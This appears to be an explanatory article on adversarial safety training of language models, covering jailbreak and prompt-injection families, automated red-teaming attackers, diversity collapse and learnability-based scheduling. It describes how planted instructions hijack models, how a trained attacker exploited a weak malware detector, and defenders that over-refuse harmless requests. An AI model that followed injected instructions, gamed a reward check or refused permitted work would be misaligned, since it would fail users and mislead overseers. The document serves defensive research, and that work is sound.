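# Scheduling attack examples by learnability in the safety training of language models

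## Training a language model against many kinds of attack

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, called the prompt. Developers then train it further to answer questions, use software tools and decline harmful requests. People keep finding prompts that get around the training to decline harmful requests. Developers usually collect these prompts and train the model to respond safely to them. This is called adversarial training, and the model that learns to resist the attacks is called the defender. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so developers have to decide which ones to train the defender on, in what proportions and in what order. Scheduling by learnability means basing that decision on how much the defender can still learn from each attack.

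### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack families

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the model's own user tries to get around the restrictions on what the model may output. In a typical jailbreak, the user tells the model to play a character who has no rules, then asks that character for something the model would otherwise refuse.

In a prompt injection, the attacker's text tries to override instructions from someone with more authority. The injection is direct when the attacker types it as the user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, forbids it to reveal a PIN, and the user asks for the PIN anyway. An indirect injection comes from a third party, who plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email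 or a web page. In an example from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a program that finds prime numbers, but the accompanying data contains a buried instruction to give an anagram of the word "fire", and a hijacked model follows it.

The defender should decline a jailbreak request, or give whatever part of the answer is safe. If the attack is an indirect injection, the defender should instead ignore the planted note and finish the user's task, since the user has done nothing wrong and is often the person the attack would hurt.

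An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same technique, and NIST sorts direct attacks into such families. Some attacks use computer search to optimise a string of characters. Some, such as role-play, create a conflict between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its safety training. Others rewrite the request in a form that the safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. The last family uses a second model, the attacker, to write and refine attacks automatically.

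The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of choice. *TERM* (2026) tests seven jailbreak families and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests five. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) count two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, as separate families in their experiments but put them in the same family in their survey of earlier work. When training is divided among families, this choice affects how much of it each technique gets. If four families have equal shares, splitting one of them in two makes five equal shares, and the attacks in the split family go from a quarter of the training to two fifths.

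### The training loop

Adversarial training repeats three steps: find attacks that work on the current defender, score the responses, and update the defender. In Chen and colleagues' method, an attacker model proposes eight candidate injections for each training example, the current defender responds to all of them, and a judge model rates from 1 to 10 how far each response went towards the injected goal. The attacker uses the ratings to propose new candidates. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection goes into the training batch used to update the defender. Training a model with 8 billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

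The effort seems worthwhile. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained on simple injections made from a fixed template. When it was applied to that same 8-billion-parameter model, a benchmark's standard attacks succeeded only 1.8 per cent of the time, but a search that could make 800 attempts per case succeeded in 89.1 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues reduced the search's success rate to 12.3 per cent. They changed both the training attacks and the loss function, and measured the effect of each. Across three search-based attacks, stronger training attacks cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

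The attack success rate, *a*, is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model misbehave. Published figures, such as the 89.1 per cent above, often give instead the share of test cases in which at least one of many attempts works. That share can be much higher than *a*. For example, an attack with *a* = 0.001 has about a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 800 independent attempts.

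Measuring an attack's success also requires a definition of misbehaving. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues used searches the response for a telltale word, even inside a longer word, so it counts "indicate" as saying "cat". When they read 1,024 responses themselves, they found 67 false successes of this sort. A stricter rule, which required nine separate calls to judge models to all agree, produced none. Markasserithodi and colleagues grade responses by how specific and convincing they are, because the bare success rate gives full credit to "empty jailbreaks", in which the model does not refuse but says nothing useful.

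With several families in play, the defender minimises a weighted sum of losses:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,L_k(\theta),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1.$$

Here θ stands for the defender's parameters, L_k is the average loss on attacks from family k, and w_k is that family's mixture weight, which in practice is the probability that the next attack in training comes from family k. Drawing attacks at random from a pool also sets the weights, because each family's weight is then its share of the pool. A curriculum is a rule that changes the choice of examples during training. Most recipes also include ordinary tasks. Guo and colleagues, for example, mix in tasks such as writing and tool use so that the defender does not lose those skills. The share of ordinary tasks can have its own weight or stay fixed.

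### Three ways to update the defender

What goes into L_k depends on the training method, and the methods treat an attack that the defender already resists quite differently.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model answers a prompt x with a finished target response y. The loss is −log π_θ(y | x), where π_θ is the probability the model assigns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes several training methods in a common notation, in which SFT multiplies every example's gradient (the direction and size of the parameter change) by the same coefficient, 1. An attack the model handles badly therefore gets no extra emphasis, although the gradient does shrink as the target response becomes near certain. SFT also needs a target response for every prompt. The model produces few safe responses of its own to attacks that still work, so Markasserithodi and colleagues had to sample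 many responses from a partly trained defender and keep the best refusals. When the samples contained no refusal, another model wrote one.

Preference training uses a pair of responses to the same prompt, a better one y_w and a worse one y_l. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived as a replacement for a more elaborate reinforcement learning procedure. For any response y, let h(y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that response. The margin for a pair is then

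$$m=\beta\,\bigl[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\bigr],$$

and the loss is −log σ(m). Here σ is the logistic function, π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the defender before training, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the defender to that reference. For the prime-number example, y_w is the program and y_l is the anagram. Each pair's gradient carries a factor σ(−m). At the start m is zero and the factor is one half. When m reaches 3 the factor has dropped to about 0.05. DPO thus has a modest kind of scheduling built in, since pairs that the defender already orders correctly by a wide margin count for little. They still take up places in the batch. Chen and colleagues object that the reference model is itself easy to hijack, which makes it a poor anchor on attacked inputs; their replacement loss computes the reference probabilities on the input without the injection.

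Reinforcement learning needs no finished target, only a way to score what the defender produces. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematics problems, the defender writes a group of G responses to one prompt and each receives a reward r_i. The method then compares every response with its own group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}.$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s_r is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage A_i more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits that keep each step small. Suppose the model gives eight responses to an attack, and each safe response gets a reward of 1 and each unsafe one 0. If six are safe, each safe response has an advantage of about 0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73. If all eight are safe or all eight are unsafe, every reward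 equals the average and the prompt contributes no learning signal. Because advantages are computed by comparing responses within a group, the groups tend to be large. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

### What goes wrong with an unscheduled pool

Suppose a developer has collected 10,000 attacks, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard, and samples them uniformly, one per training step. The weights are then 0.9 for easy attacks and 0.1 for hard ones. If the defender needs about 500 easy examples to resist easy attacks reliably, it reaches that point after about 560 steps. In one pass through the pool, about 8,500 easy attacks then remain, so nine tenths of the remaining steps train the defender on attacks it can already resist. Under GRPO with eight responses per prompt, the developer has to generate and score about 68,000 responses that produce almost no gradient.

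The average success rate can hide a model's weakness to hard attacks. If easy attacks now succeed 1 per cent of the time and hard ones 80 per cent, the average over the pool is 8.9 per cent, which makes the model look fairly robust.

The proportions here are invented, but the pattern occurs in real training runs. *DAPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, found that the number of prompts the model always answered correctly kept growing during training, so each batch held fewer prompts that provided a training signal. It discarded prompts on which every response had succeeded or every response had failed, and kept sampling until the batch was full. In safety training, Guo and colleagues saw the reward level off on their two simpler groups of tasks, even though their attacker wrote new attacks against the current defender throughout.

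Raising the weight of the hard attacks is the obvious fix, but it makes the model train on the same attacks more often. With weights of one half each, 10,000 steps would go through every hard attack five times. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to the particular attack patterns in a limited dataset and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. A small family of hard attacks may therefore need more attacks as well as more weight.

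Training only on the hardest attacks can cause a different problem, because GRPO has no safe response to reinforce if an attack works every time. Markasserithodi and colleagues had this problem when they trained a defender on about 800 plain harmful requests, most of which it already refused, and about 800 rewritten versions that had already got past it. In both sets, most responses to a given prompt earned similar rewards, so the gradient was close to zero. Reinforcement learning still raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewritten requests from zero to 48 per cent, which gave the supervised fine-tuning that followed some refusals to build on.

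The other danger is over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests. If every training prompt is an attack and refusing always earns the reward, a model can earn full reward by refusing everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless features of the harmful training prompts, which come to trigger refusals on their own. The words "drop" and "execute", for instance, are everyday commands in database code, but they can also cause a safety-trained model to refuse. Hard attacks plausibly make this worse, since many of them work by looking like legitimate requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that earlier adversarial defences refused more benign prompts as the attacks in training grew more intense. Their own defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused more often when a harmless prompt involved fiction or role-play, and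 its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refuses malicious requests on cybersecurity tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refuses more.

Developers discourage needless refusals by penalizing them in training. Guo and colleagues include tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as failure, such as a request for a password that the system message supplies and describes as not confidential. Their model's score on tests of that type rose from 0.79 to 1.00, while its score on a separate over-refusal test barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues reward the defender only if it both resists the attack and completes the original task, so a blanket refusal earns nothing.

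### Difficulty, learnability and harm

A schedule has to account for three separate properties of each attack. Sorting the attacks by a single score is not enough, because these properties often imply different orders.

An attack's difficulty is how far the current defender is from resisting it, so it depends on the defender as much as on the attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that obfuscation attacks, which disguise the request, had the highest overall success rate of the five attack families. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found fixed obfuscation almost completely ineffective against those two much stronger models, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts. The two studies used different attacks and judges,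 so the comparison is loose. Still, a developer who used difficulty ratings from the small models would devote much of a large model's training to attacks it already resists.

Learnability is how much the defender can gain now from training on an attack. It is low for an attack that never works. Under GRPO, the defender also learns nothing from an attack that always works, so a common measure for pass-or-fail outcomes is a(1−a), where a is the attack's success rate. This is highest when the attack succeeds half the time. With supervised fine-tuning, the defender can learn immediately from an attack that always works if somebody has written the safe response. Learnability also changes during training, so an attack that is useless now may be very useful a thousand steps later.

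Neither of the other two measures captures how much harm an attack would do if it succeeded. A trick that makes a model swear may work half the time, which gives it the highest possible learnability, 0.25. One that extracts instructions for a dangerous pathogen might work once in 500 attempts, for a learnability of about 0.002. Anthropic assesses harm separately when it tests finished models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it grades jailbreaks by severity and reports no evidence of one at the critical level. Wallace and colleagues include harm in training, through a reward for jailbreak tasks that measures how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful possible answer. A schedule based only on learnability would give the pathogen attack almost no weight, so a developer who wants it in the training mix has to set a minimum weight for it based on its harm.

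## Collecting attacks that stay varied

A minimum weight for a dangerous attack family has no effect if the pool contains no attacks from that family. Each family changes the defender only through its own term in the weighted loss, w_k L_k, which the developer cannot compute without examples. The developer also cannot measure the family's success rate, and so cannot tell whether the family is easy, hard or worth training on. Any resistance the defender gains to a missing family is a side effect of training on the others.

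Training on one set of attacks can protect a model well against unseen attacks or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues tested the template-trained Meta-SecAlign and their own defender against PISmith, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Neither defender had been trained on PISmith's attacks. Within ten tries, PISmith succeeded in 95.1 per cent of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0 per cent against Chen and colleagues' defender, although some of that difference came from that defender's new loss function. No weighting of Meta-SecAlign's training examples could have fixed its weakness, because they contained only one kind of injection.

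### What each source of attacks costs

Google collects prompt injections against its Workspace office software from four sources: penetration tests by people, automated red teaming (simulated attacks run by software), outsiders rewarded for reporting vulnerabilities, and published attacks. Its staff reproduce each new attack, check it for duplicates, and file it by technique and impact. People are slow and expensive, but they can invent techniques that no automated search was programmed to look for.

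Attack examples take almost no effort to produce from templates. Meta-SecAlign's recipe uses a fixed template to paste an instruction from one ordinary training example at the start or end of another example's data. The recipe produces 19,157 training pairs from the dataset that Chen and colleagues used. The texts look varied because the pasted instructions differ, but the attack technique hardly changes.

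Stronger attacks take computation, and adversarial training has to pay for them again and again as the defender changes. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to generate them:

- Gradient methods use the defender's own gradients to optimise a string of characters. The fastest take about one minute per example on one GPU, the kind of processor that runs these models. The strings are usually unreadable, and a simple filter for improbable text catches them. Chen and colleagues also tried optimising the defender's numerical inputs directly, which was faster but did not work well.
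- Search methods ask an existing model to propose and refine readable attacks. Many queries can run at once, which is why Chen and colleagues chose this approach.
- A trained attacker needs reinforcement learning of its own, repeated as the defender improves. Chen and colleagues consider this almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies.

The compute gap between search and gradient methods is smaller than it looks. The search-based run took 288 GPU-hours in all, or about 0.9 GPU-minutes per example. Gradient attacks at one minute each would have taken about 319 GPU-hours, plus training. But the 288 hours exclude the compute that commercial models used to answer the search run's attacker and judge queries. At 240 attempts per example, the judge scored about 4.6 million responses.

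A developer can save attacks and reuse them instead of running a new search for each model. Chen and colleagues saved the injections they had found against an 8-billion-parameter model and used them to train a 27-billion-parameter one. The training took 7 hours on 8 GPUs. Across three attack methods not used in training, the average attack success rate was 9.2 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for the template-trained version of the same model. The saved attacks were evidently useful for training a model they had not been optimised against. However, they are a fixed dataset from one search method, so they do not adapt when the defending model develops new weaknesses.

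The verdict on trained attackers may be too pessimistic, at least for small models. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker alongside a small defender, running each job on a single GPU. Each of the three runs produced 36,864 attacks. Although the defender trained on successful attacks throughout, the median success rate of the attacks rose from about 4 per cent in the first three attacker updates to about 40 per cent in the last three. These runs show that a small laboratory can train a strong attacker, but not that it can get a robust defender this way.

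### Dividing the pool into families

Collected attacks have to be sorted into families, because mixture weights apply to families. A single list of techniques leaves out what each attack is meant to obtain. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents Rainbow Teaming, which sorts attacks on a grid. One axis lists risk categories, such as fraud or violence, and the other lists attack styles, such as role-play or slang. Each cell keeps the most effective prompt found so far for its combination.

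To fill the grid, the program picks a stored prompt and has a language model rewrite it to fit the category and style of another cell. It then sends the new prompt to the target model. A judge model compares the response with the one produced by the prompt already in that cell, and the program keeps the prompt that led to the more harmful response. A prompt that works in one cell can become the starting point for attacks in others. Developers have used the method to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

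For scheduling, the styles correspond to attack families defined by technique, and the risk categories help a developer identify where the potential harm may justify a minimum weight. Google similarly files attacks by technique and impact.

Cutting the families too coarsely makes their measurements misleading. Suppose a family contains two sorts of attack in equal numbers, one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 98 per cent of the time. The family's average success rate is 0.5, so a(1−a) comes out at 0.25, the highest possible value. Yet each attack on its own has a learnability of only about 0.02. In general, if ā is the average success rate over the attacks in a family,

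$$\text{mean}\bigl[a(1-a)\bigr]=\bar a(1-\bar a)-\text{Var}(a).$$

Estimating learnability from a family's average success rate overstates the average learnability of its attacks by exactly the variance of their success rates. When that variance is high, a schedule that uses the average would train heavily on the family and gain little from it.

Coarse labels can also hide a loss of variety. Tava automatically sorted attacks into seven families plus "Other". A later analysis of the same experiments found that in one run, the mix of families became more even during training, rising from the equivalent of 2.5 equally common families to 3.6. Over the same period, attacks of the same family on the same request became much more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

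Very fine families have the opposite problem, because each gets too few attempts to measure its success rate reliably. With 1,000 attempts spread evenly over five families, the standard error of a success rate near one half is about 3.5 percentage points. Spread over a grid of 100 cells, the same attempts leave ten per cell and a standard error of about 16 points, so the weights would mostly reflect noise. An equal split also gives extra weight to near-copies that end up in separate families, as the earlier four-family example showed. A reasonable compromise is to collect attacks on a fine grid but set weights for groups of cells, splitting a group when the success rates inside it differ widely.

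### How a trained attacker loses its variety

A trained attacker can produce any number of attacks, but they tend to become alike. The reward alone can cause this narrowing, called diversity collapse. Tava trained the attacker with GRPO on groups of 16 attacks per harmful request, giving a reward of 1 to each attack that worked and 0 to the rest.

Early in training, few attacks work. If one of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.87 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, so a single lucky attack strongly affects the update. Later, many attacks work, and the update depends on small differences in their success rates. Suppose two patterns, A and B, are equally common at first and succeed 62 and 52 per cent of the time. The average success rate is then 57 per cent, so attacks of pattern A have an average advantage of about +0.10 and those of pattern B about −0.10. Training therefore makes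 pattern B rarer, even though it works more than half the time.

The next batch contains more of pattern A, so more of the successful attacks follow pattern A, and the process repeats. If each update multiplied the odds of A over B by 1.2, then 24 updates would take A from half of the attacks to nearly 99 per cent. Nothing in the reward counteracts this. When all 16 attacks on a request follow pattern A and all succeed, every advantage is zero, so the update does not penalise repetition.

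To measure the narrowing, Tava converts every attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For each request b, d_b is the average distance between all pairs of attacks on that request. Attack diversity retention (ADR) after u attacker updates is

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacker's output is as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of its spread. In the first study, the three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava stopped the runs after seeing that diversity had fallen, which makes the reported confidence intervals somewhat less trustworthy. However, the three separate runs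 ended within 0.02 of one another, which is good evidence that the effect is real in this setup.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause by changing one part of the loop at a time. One run trained the attacker and defender together, as before. Another froze the defender, and a third halved the attacker's learning rate while the defender kept training. All success figures are for attacks on the original defender.

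| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks succeeding, iteration 12 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.163 |
| Share of attacks succeeding, iteration 24 | 0.837 | 0.673 | 0.534 |

The attacker also narrowed against a frozen defender, so the defender's adaptation cannot be the whole cause. At iteration 12 the defender's updates seem to have preserved most of the variety, but by iteration 24 that benefit had almost disappeared. The lower learning rate looks better in the table mainly because its attacker had made less progress. Among checkpoints where 40 to 50 per cent of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 with co-training, 0.75 with the lower learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender.

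The gap at iteration 12 may be misleading because each condition had only one run. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until after iteration 2, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point. The co-trained value of 0.891 is also the highest of four, since the three runs in the first study had values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12. The frozen run's 0.496 is still unusually low compared with the average of all four, 0.763. I think defender updates probably delay narrowing, but one run per condition is too few to tell by how much.

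The records of individual attacks fit the reward explanation. In all 72 attacker updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks on the same requests. In the three new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous batch had succeeded. One four-word opening appeared in at most 16 per cent of the co-trained attacker's output around iterations 7 to 11 and in more than 83 per cent by iterations 21 to 24, while attacks with other openings still worked about half the time.

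Tava did not measure whether an update made the winning attacks more probable, and in the three earlier runs a family's success in one batch barely predicted its share of the next. Some patterns win more often, perhaps because the defender is weak against them or because the single judge model is more likely to count them as successes.

The narrowing also changes the defender's training. In the co-trained run, the share of the defender's attack examples that used hypothetical framing rose from 16 to 56 per cent over the first six rounds, although nobody had chosen that proportion. When a trained attacker supplies the pool, the defender trains on attack types in whatever proportions the attacker produces them, unless the developer sorts and resamples the attacks.

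### A trained attacker that stayed varied

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker with the same group-relative method, against several target models and with several settings. The more successful of the resulting attackers also produced more diverse successful attacks.

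The two results are compatible because Tava followed one attacker over time, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues compared finished attackers with one another. They too found some loss of diversity from training, as the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers.

The attackers also received very different instructions. Tava gave the attacker only the harmful request and some context, and let it choose a strategy. Padmakumar and colleagues had another model write up to 100 specific examples of each harmful goal and 20 ways to disguise a request. Each prompt to the attacker named one example and one disguise, and the attacks generally used both. Each goal had up to 2,000 combinations, so much of the variety came from the prompts, and the reward could not remove it. In an earlier experiment with a single goal and an automatic detector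 as the reward, the attacks were simpler and the attacker more often exploited the detector. For example, the malware detector checked only whether the response contained code, so a vague request for a security script was enough to trigger it.

Specifying the technique in the prompt is therefore an easy way to keep an attacker's attempts varied, but it works only for techniques that a person or model has thought to list.

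### Rewarding novelty

A more direct remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty as well as success. The reward becomes success plus λ times a novelty score, where λ sets how much novelty counts. Tava cites curiosity-driven red teaming, which adds a novelty objective, and a method by Beutel and colleagues that rewards attacks for differing from past ones.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried a bonus of this kind. They collected attacks from the untrained model, then rewarded each new attack for having a low average similarity to that collection. In one setting, the bonus slightly reduced success on the goals used in training, but it raised success on new goals and made the successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. In another setting, which had produced the best attacker without the bonus, training collapsed and the attacks almost never worked. The researchers could not explain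 the failure and lacked the computing budget to tune the weights.

Two features of the design may have contributed. First, the bonus had the same weight as success and did not depend on it, so an attacker could earn it with unusual attacks that failed. Giving the bonus only to successful attacks would prevent this. Second, the comparison set was fixed, so an attacker could earn the full bonus by writing the same attack every time, provided the attack was unlike anything the untrained model had written. Comparing each attack with the attacker's own recent output stops repeated attacks from earning the full bonus.

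Reworded attacks are harder to rule out. Novelty scores usually compare either words or embeddings, and Tava's second study shows that a word-based score can miss a large loss of variety. The study measured how few three-word sequences the attacks on each request had in common, and this distance stayed within 4 per cent of its starting value in every run. Over the same period, the co-trained and frozen attackers lost almost half their spread by the embedding measure. A reward based on shared word sequences would have given both attackers almost the maximum score for novelty, even as one opening came to dominate their output.

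Embeddings are harder to fool, but they also respond to features unrelated to technique, such as attack length. The attacks in Tava's runs grew 1.4 to 1.9 times longer, and comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final ADR of the co-trained run from 0.55 to 0.68. An attacker could exploit the same sensitivity by changing an attack's tone, setting or language while keeping the trick intact. A stricter test would train a copy of the defender on the old attack and check whether the new one still works. If it doesn't, the new attack adds little to the pool, however different it looks. Testing every attack this way would take too much compute, but a developer could test a sample to check a score that needs less compute.

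### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach changes the attacker's training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacks with the highest reward, whereas a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each attack y with a probability proportional to its reward R(y). Patterns A and B above have success rates of 62 and 52 per cent. If there are equally many possible attacks of each kind, a trained GFlowNet would draw about 54 per cent of its attacks from A and 46 per cent from B, while a reward maximiser would draw all of them from A.

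One common training loss is

$$\bigl(\log Z+\log \pi(y)-\log R(y)\bigr)^2,$$

where π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes y, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all attacks. R has to be positive, so failed attacks get a small value instead of zero. The loss is zero when π(y) = R(y)/Z. If the attacker writes a successful attack more often than its share of the reward warrants, training makes that attack less likely, which a success-only reward never does for a winner in a mixed group.

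The contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning is partly a matter of degree. Tava's attacker, like many others, also paid a penalty for moving away from the base model π_b. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal end point of training is itself a proportional distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_b(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Tava set β to 0.005. At that value, if one attack succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, it gains a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, at the end point. Two dozen updates stop far short of that limit, but a penalty this weak does little to protect variety. With β at 0.1, the factor would be about 2.7.

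GFlowNet sampling has no measure of variety, and rewording affects it differently. It treats every distinct text as a separate attack. If one technique can be phrased in a thousand ways that work and another in ten, the attacker will use the first about a hundred times as often, given equal success rates. The attacker no longer converges on a single text, but most of its attacks may still use one technique, so a developer needs to sort them into families before training on them.

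### Keeping an archive

Rainbow Teaming's grid is a quality-diversity archive, which keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. A new prompt can replace only the prompt in its own cell, so a very successful role-play attack cannot replace a mediocre one that uses slang. Variety here means the number of cells that hold a working attack. A reworded prompt that stays in the same cell replaces the original only if it works better.

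However, the archive stays varied only if its labels are accurate. If nobody checks that a rewritten prompt uses the style of its new cell, one trick can fill a whole row under different names. Padmakumar and colleagues had a related problem with some goals, for which no attacker ever succeeded. The model that wrote the instructions had changed these goals so much that the instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for. A grid also has no cell for a technique that its designers did not think of, which is one reason to keep human testers and published attacks among the sources.

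A developer can apply the same idea to a trained attacker's history with almost no extra effort. In Tava's co-trained run, ADR rose before it fell. At iteration 8 it was 1.105, and at least one of eight attacks succeeded for 92 per cent of the requests. Two of the three earlier runs also became more varied before they narrowed. Saving attacks from several stages of training and sorting them into families gives a more varied pool than taking them all from the final and most successful attacker.

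## Measuring learnability from how often an attack succeeds

After sorting the attacks, a developer can try each one several times on the current defender and count how often it works to estimate the attack success rate, *a*. This rate gives a rough measure of how much the defender can learn from that attack now. Most early work on this measure concerned simulated robots and similar agents. With language models, researchers have tested it mainly on mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, and a wrong answer corresponds to a successful attack.

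### The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome

Let X be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if the defender resists it. The average of X is *a*. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of X² is also *a*, and the variance is

$$\text{Var}(X)=E[X^2]-(E[X])^2=a-a^2=a(1-a).$$

The variance is zero when the attack always works or never works, and it peaks at 0.25 when the attack works half the time. A high variance means the defender gives both safe and unsafe responses to the same attack. Reinforcement learning can then make the safe responses more likely and the unsafe ones less likely.

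### Groups that give no signal

Under GRPO, a group of responses that are all safe or all unsafe gives no learning signal, because every advantage is zero. For G independent responses to one attack, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{no signal})=a^G+(1-a)^G.$$

With eight responses and *a* = 0.02, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.98⁸, or about 0.85. The defender therefore learns nothing from about 85 per cent of the groups generated for this attack.

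| *a* | *a*(1−*a*) | No signal, 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% | 44% | 4% |

Larger groups are less likely to give no signal. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on training a very large model, reports a 17 per cent drop in the no-signal rate from enlarging them. But each larger group also requires more responses. At *a* = 0.02, a single group of 64 has a 73 per cent chance of containing both outcomes, while eight groups of eight use the same number of responses and give 1.2 mixed groups on average.

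Many GRPO recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its reference model, and that penalty still acts when every response to a prompt earns the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 mathematics problems on which 512 responses had all earned the same reward. When the model trained on these problems, the penalty dominated the update. A batch full of attacks that the defender already resists could therefore move the defender slightly back towards its behaviour before training.

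No-signal groups are common. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found that, over the first 200 steps of mathematics training with groups of eight, only about 34 per cent of groups were mixed for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 44 to 49 per cent for larger models. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that only about 20 per cent of prompts gave a signal when training models to use software tools.

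### Why attacks near one half should teach the most

The size of the update also depends on *a*. Safe responses make up a share 1−*a* of the total and have an advantage of *a*/√(*a*(1−*a*)). Unsafe responses make up a share *a* and have an advantage of −(1−*a*)/√(*a*(1−*a*)). Multiplying each advantage by its share gives √(*a*(1−*a*)) in both cases, apart from the sign. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, use this to write the average gradient g for one prompt as a product:

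$$\lVert g\rVert=\sqrt{a(1-a)}\;\bigl\lVert \bar s_{\text{safe}}-\bar s_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr\rVert.$$

Here s̄_safe is the average parameter change that would make the defender's safe responses more likely, and s̄_unsafe is the corresponding average for its unsafe responses. If the difference between them stayed the same, the gradient at *a* = 0.02 would be 28 per cent of its size at *a* = 0.5.

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for methods that subtract the average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. For these methods, the squared size of the gradient is at most *a*(1−*a*) times a factor that depends on the model, and the improvement from one small step is roughly proportional to that squared size. Because *a*(1−*a*) only sets an upper limit, the model may still learn very little from an attack with a high score.

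Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model to call a coin that somebody has just tossed. The model is right half the time, which gives the question the highest possible score, but the model has nothing to learn from it. Right and wrong calls come from the same mixture of answers, so the two averages in the formula for g are equal and their difference is zero.

A judge that makes random errors has the same effect in safety training. Suppose the defender always responds safely, but the judge marks one response in ten as unsafe at random. The measured success rate is 0.1 and the learnability score is 0.09, although the true value of both is zero. A developer should therefore read some of the responses to high-scoring attacks before training the defender more on those attacks.

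Noise is a problem even with a perfect judge, because the developer estimates the gradient from a few responses. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides the squared size of the true gradient by the variance of its estimate to get a signal-to-noise ratio. The paper shows that this ratio is less than 4N*a*(1−*a*) for N responses when *a* is below one quarter or above three quarters. Eight responses to an attack with *a* = 0.02 give a ratio below 0.63, so the noise outweighs the signal. Since September 2025, the preprint has carried a notice that the team is investigating an issue that may change the results, so I give it less weight than the other two derivations.

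### Gains on mathematics problems

Foster and colleagues draw four times as many questions as a training batch needs, have the model try each one eight times, and train on the quarter with the highest estimated learnability. They tested this with three reinforcement learning methods and three sets of mathematics problems. Final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and the models matched the best result of ordinary training in about a third to two thirds of the steps.

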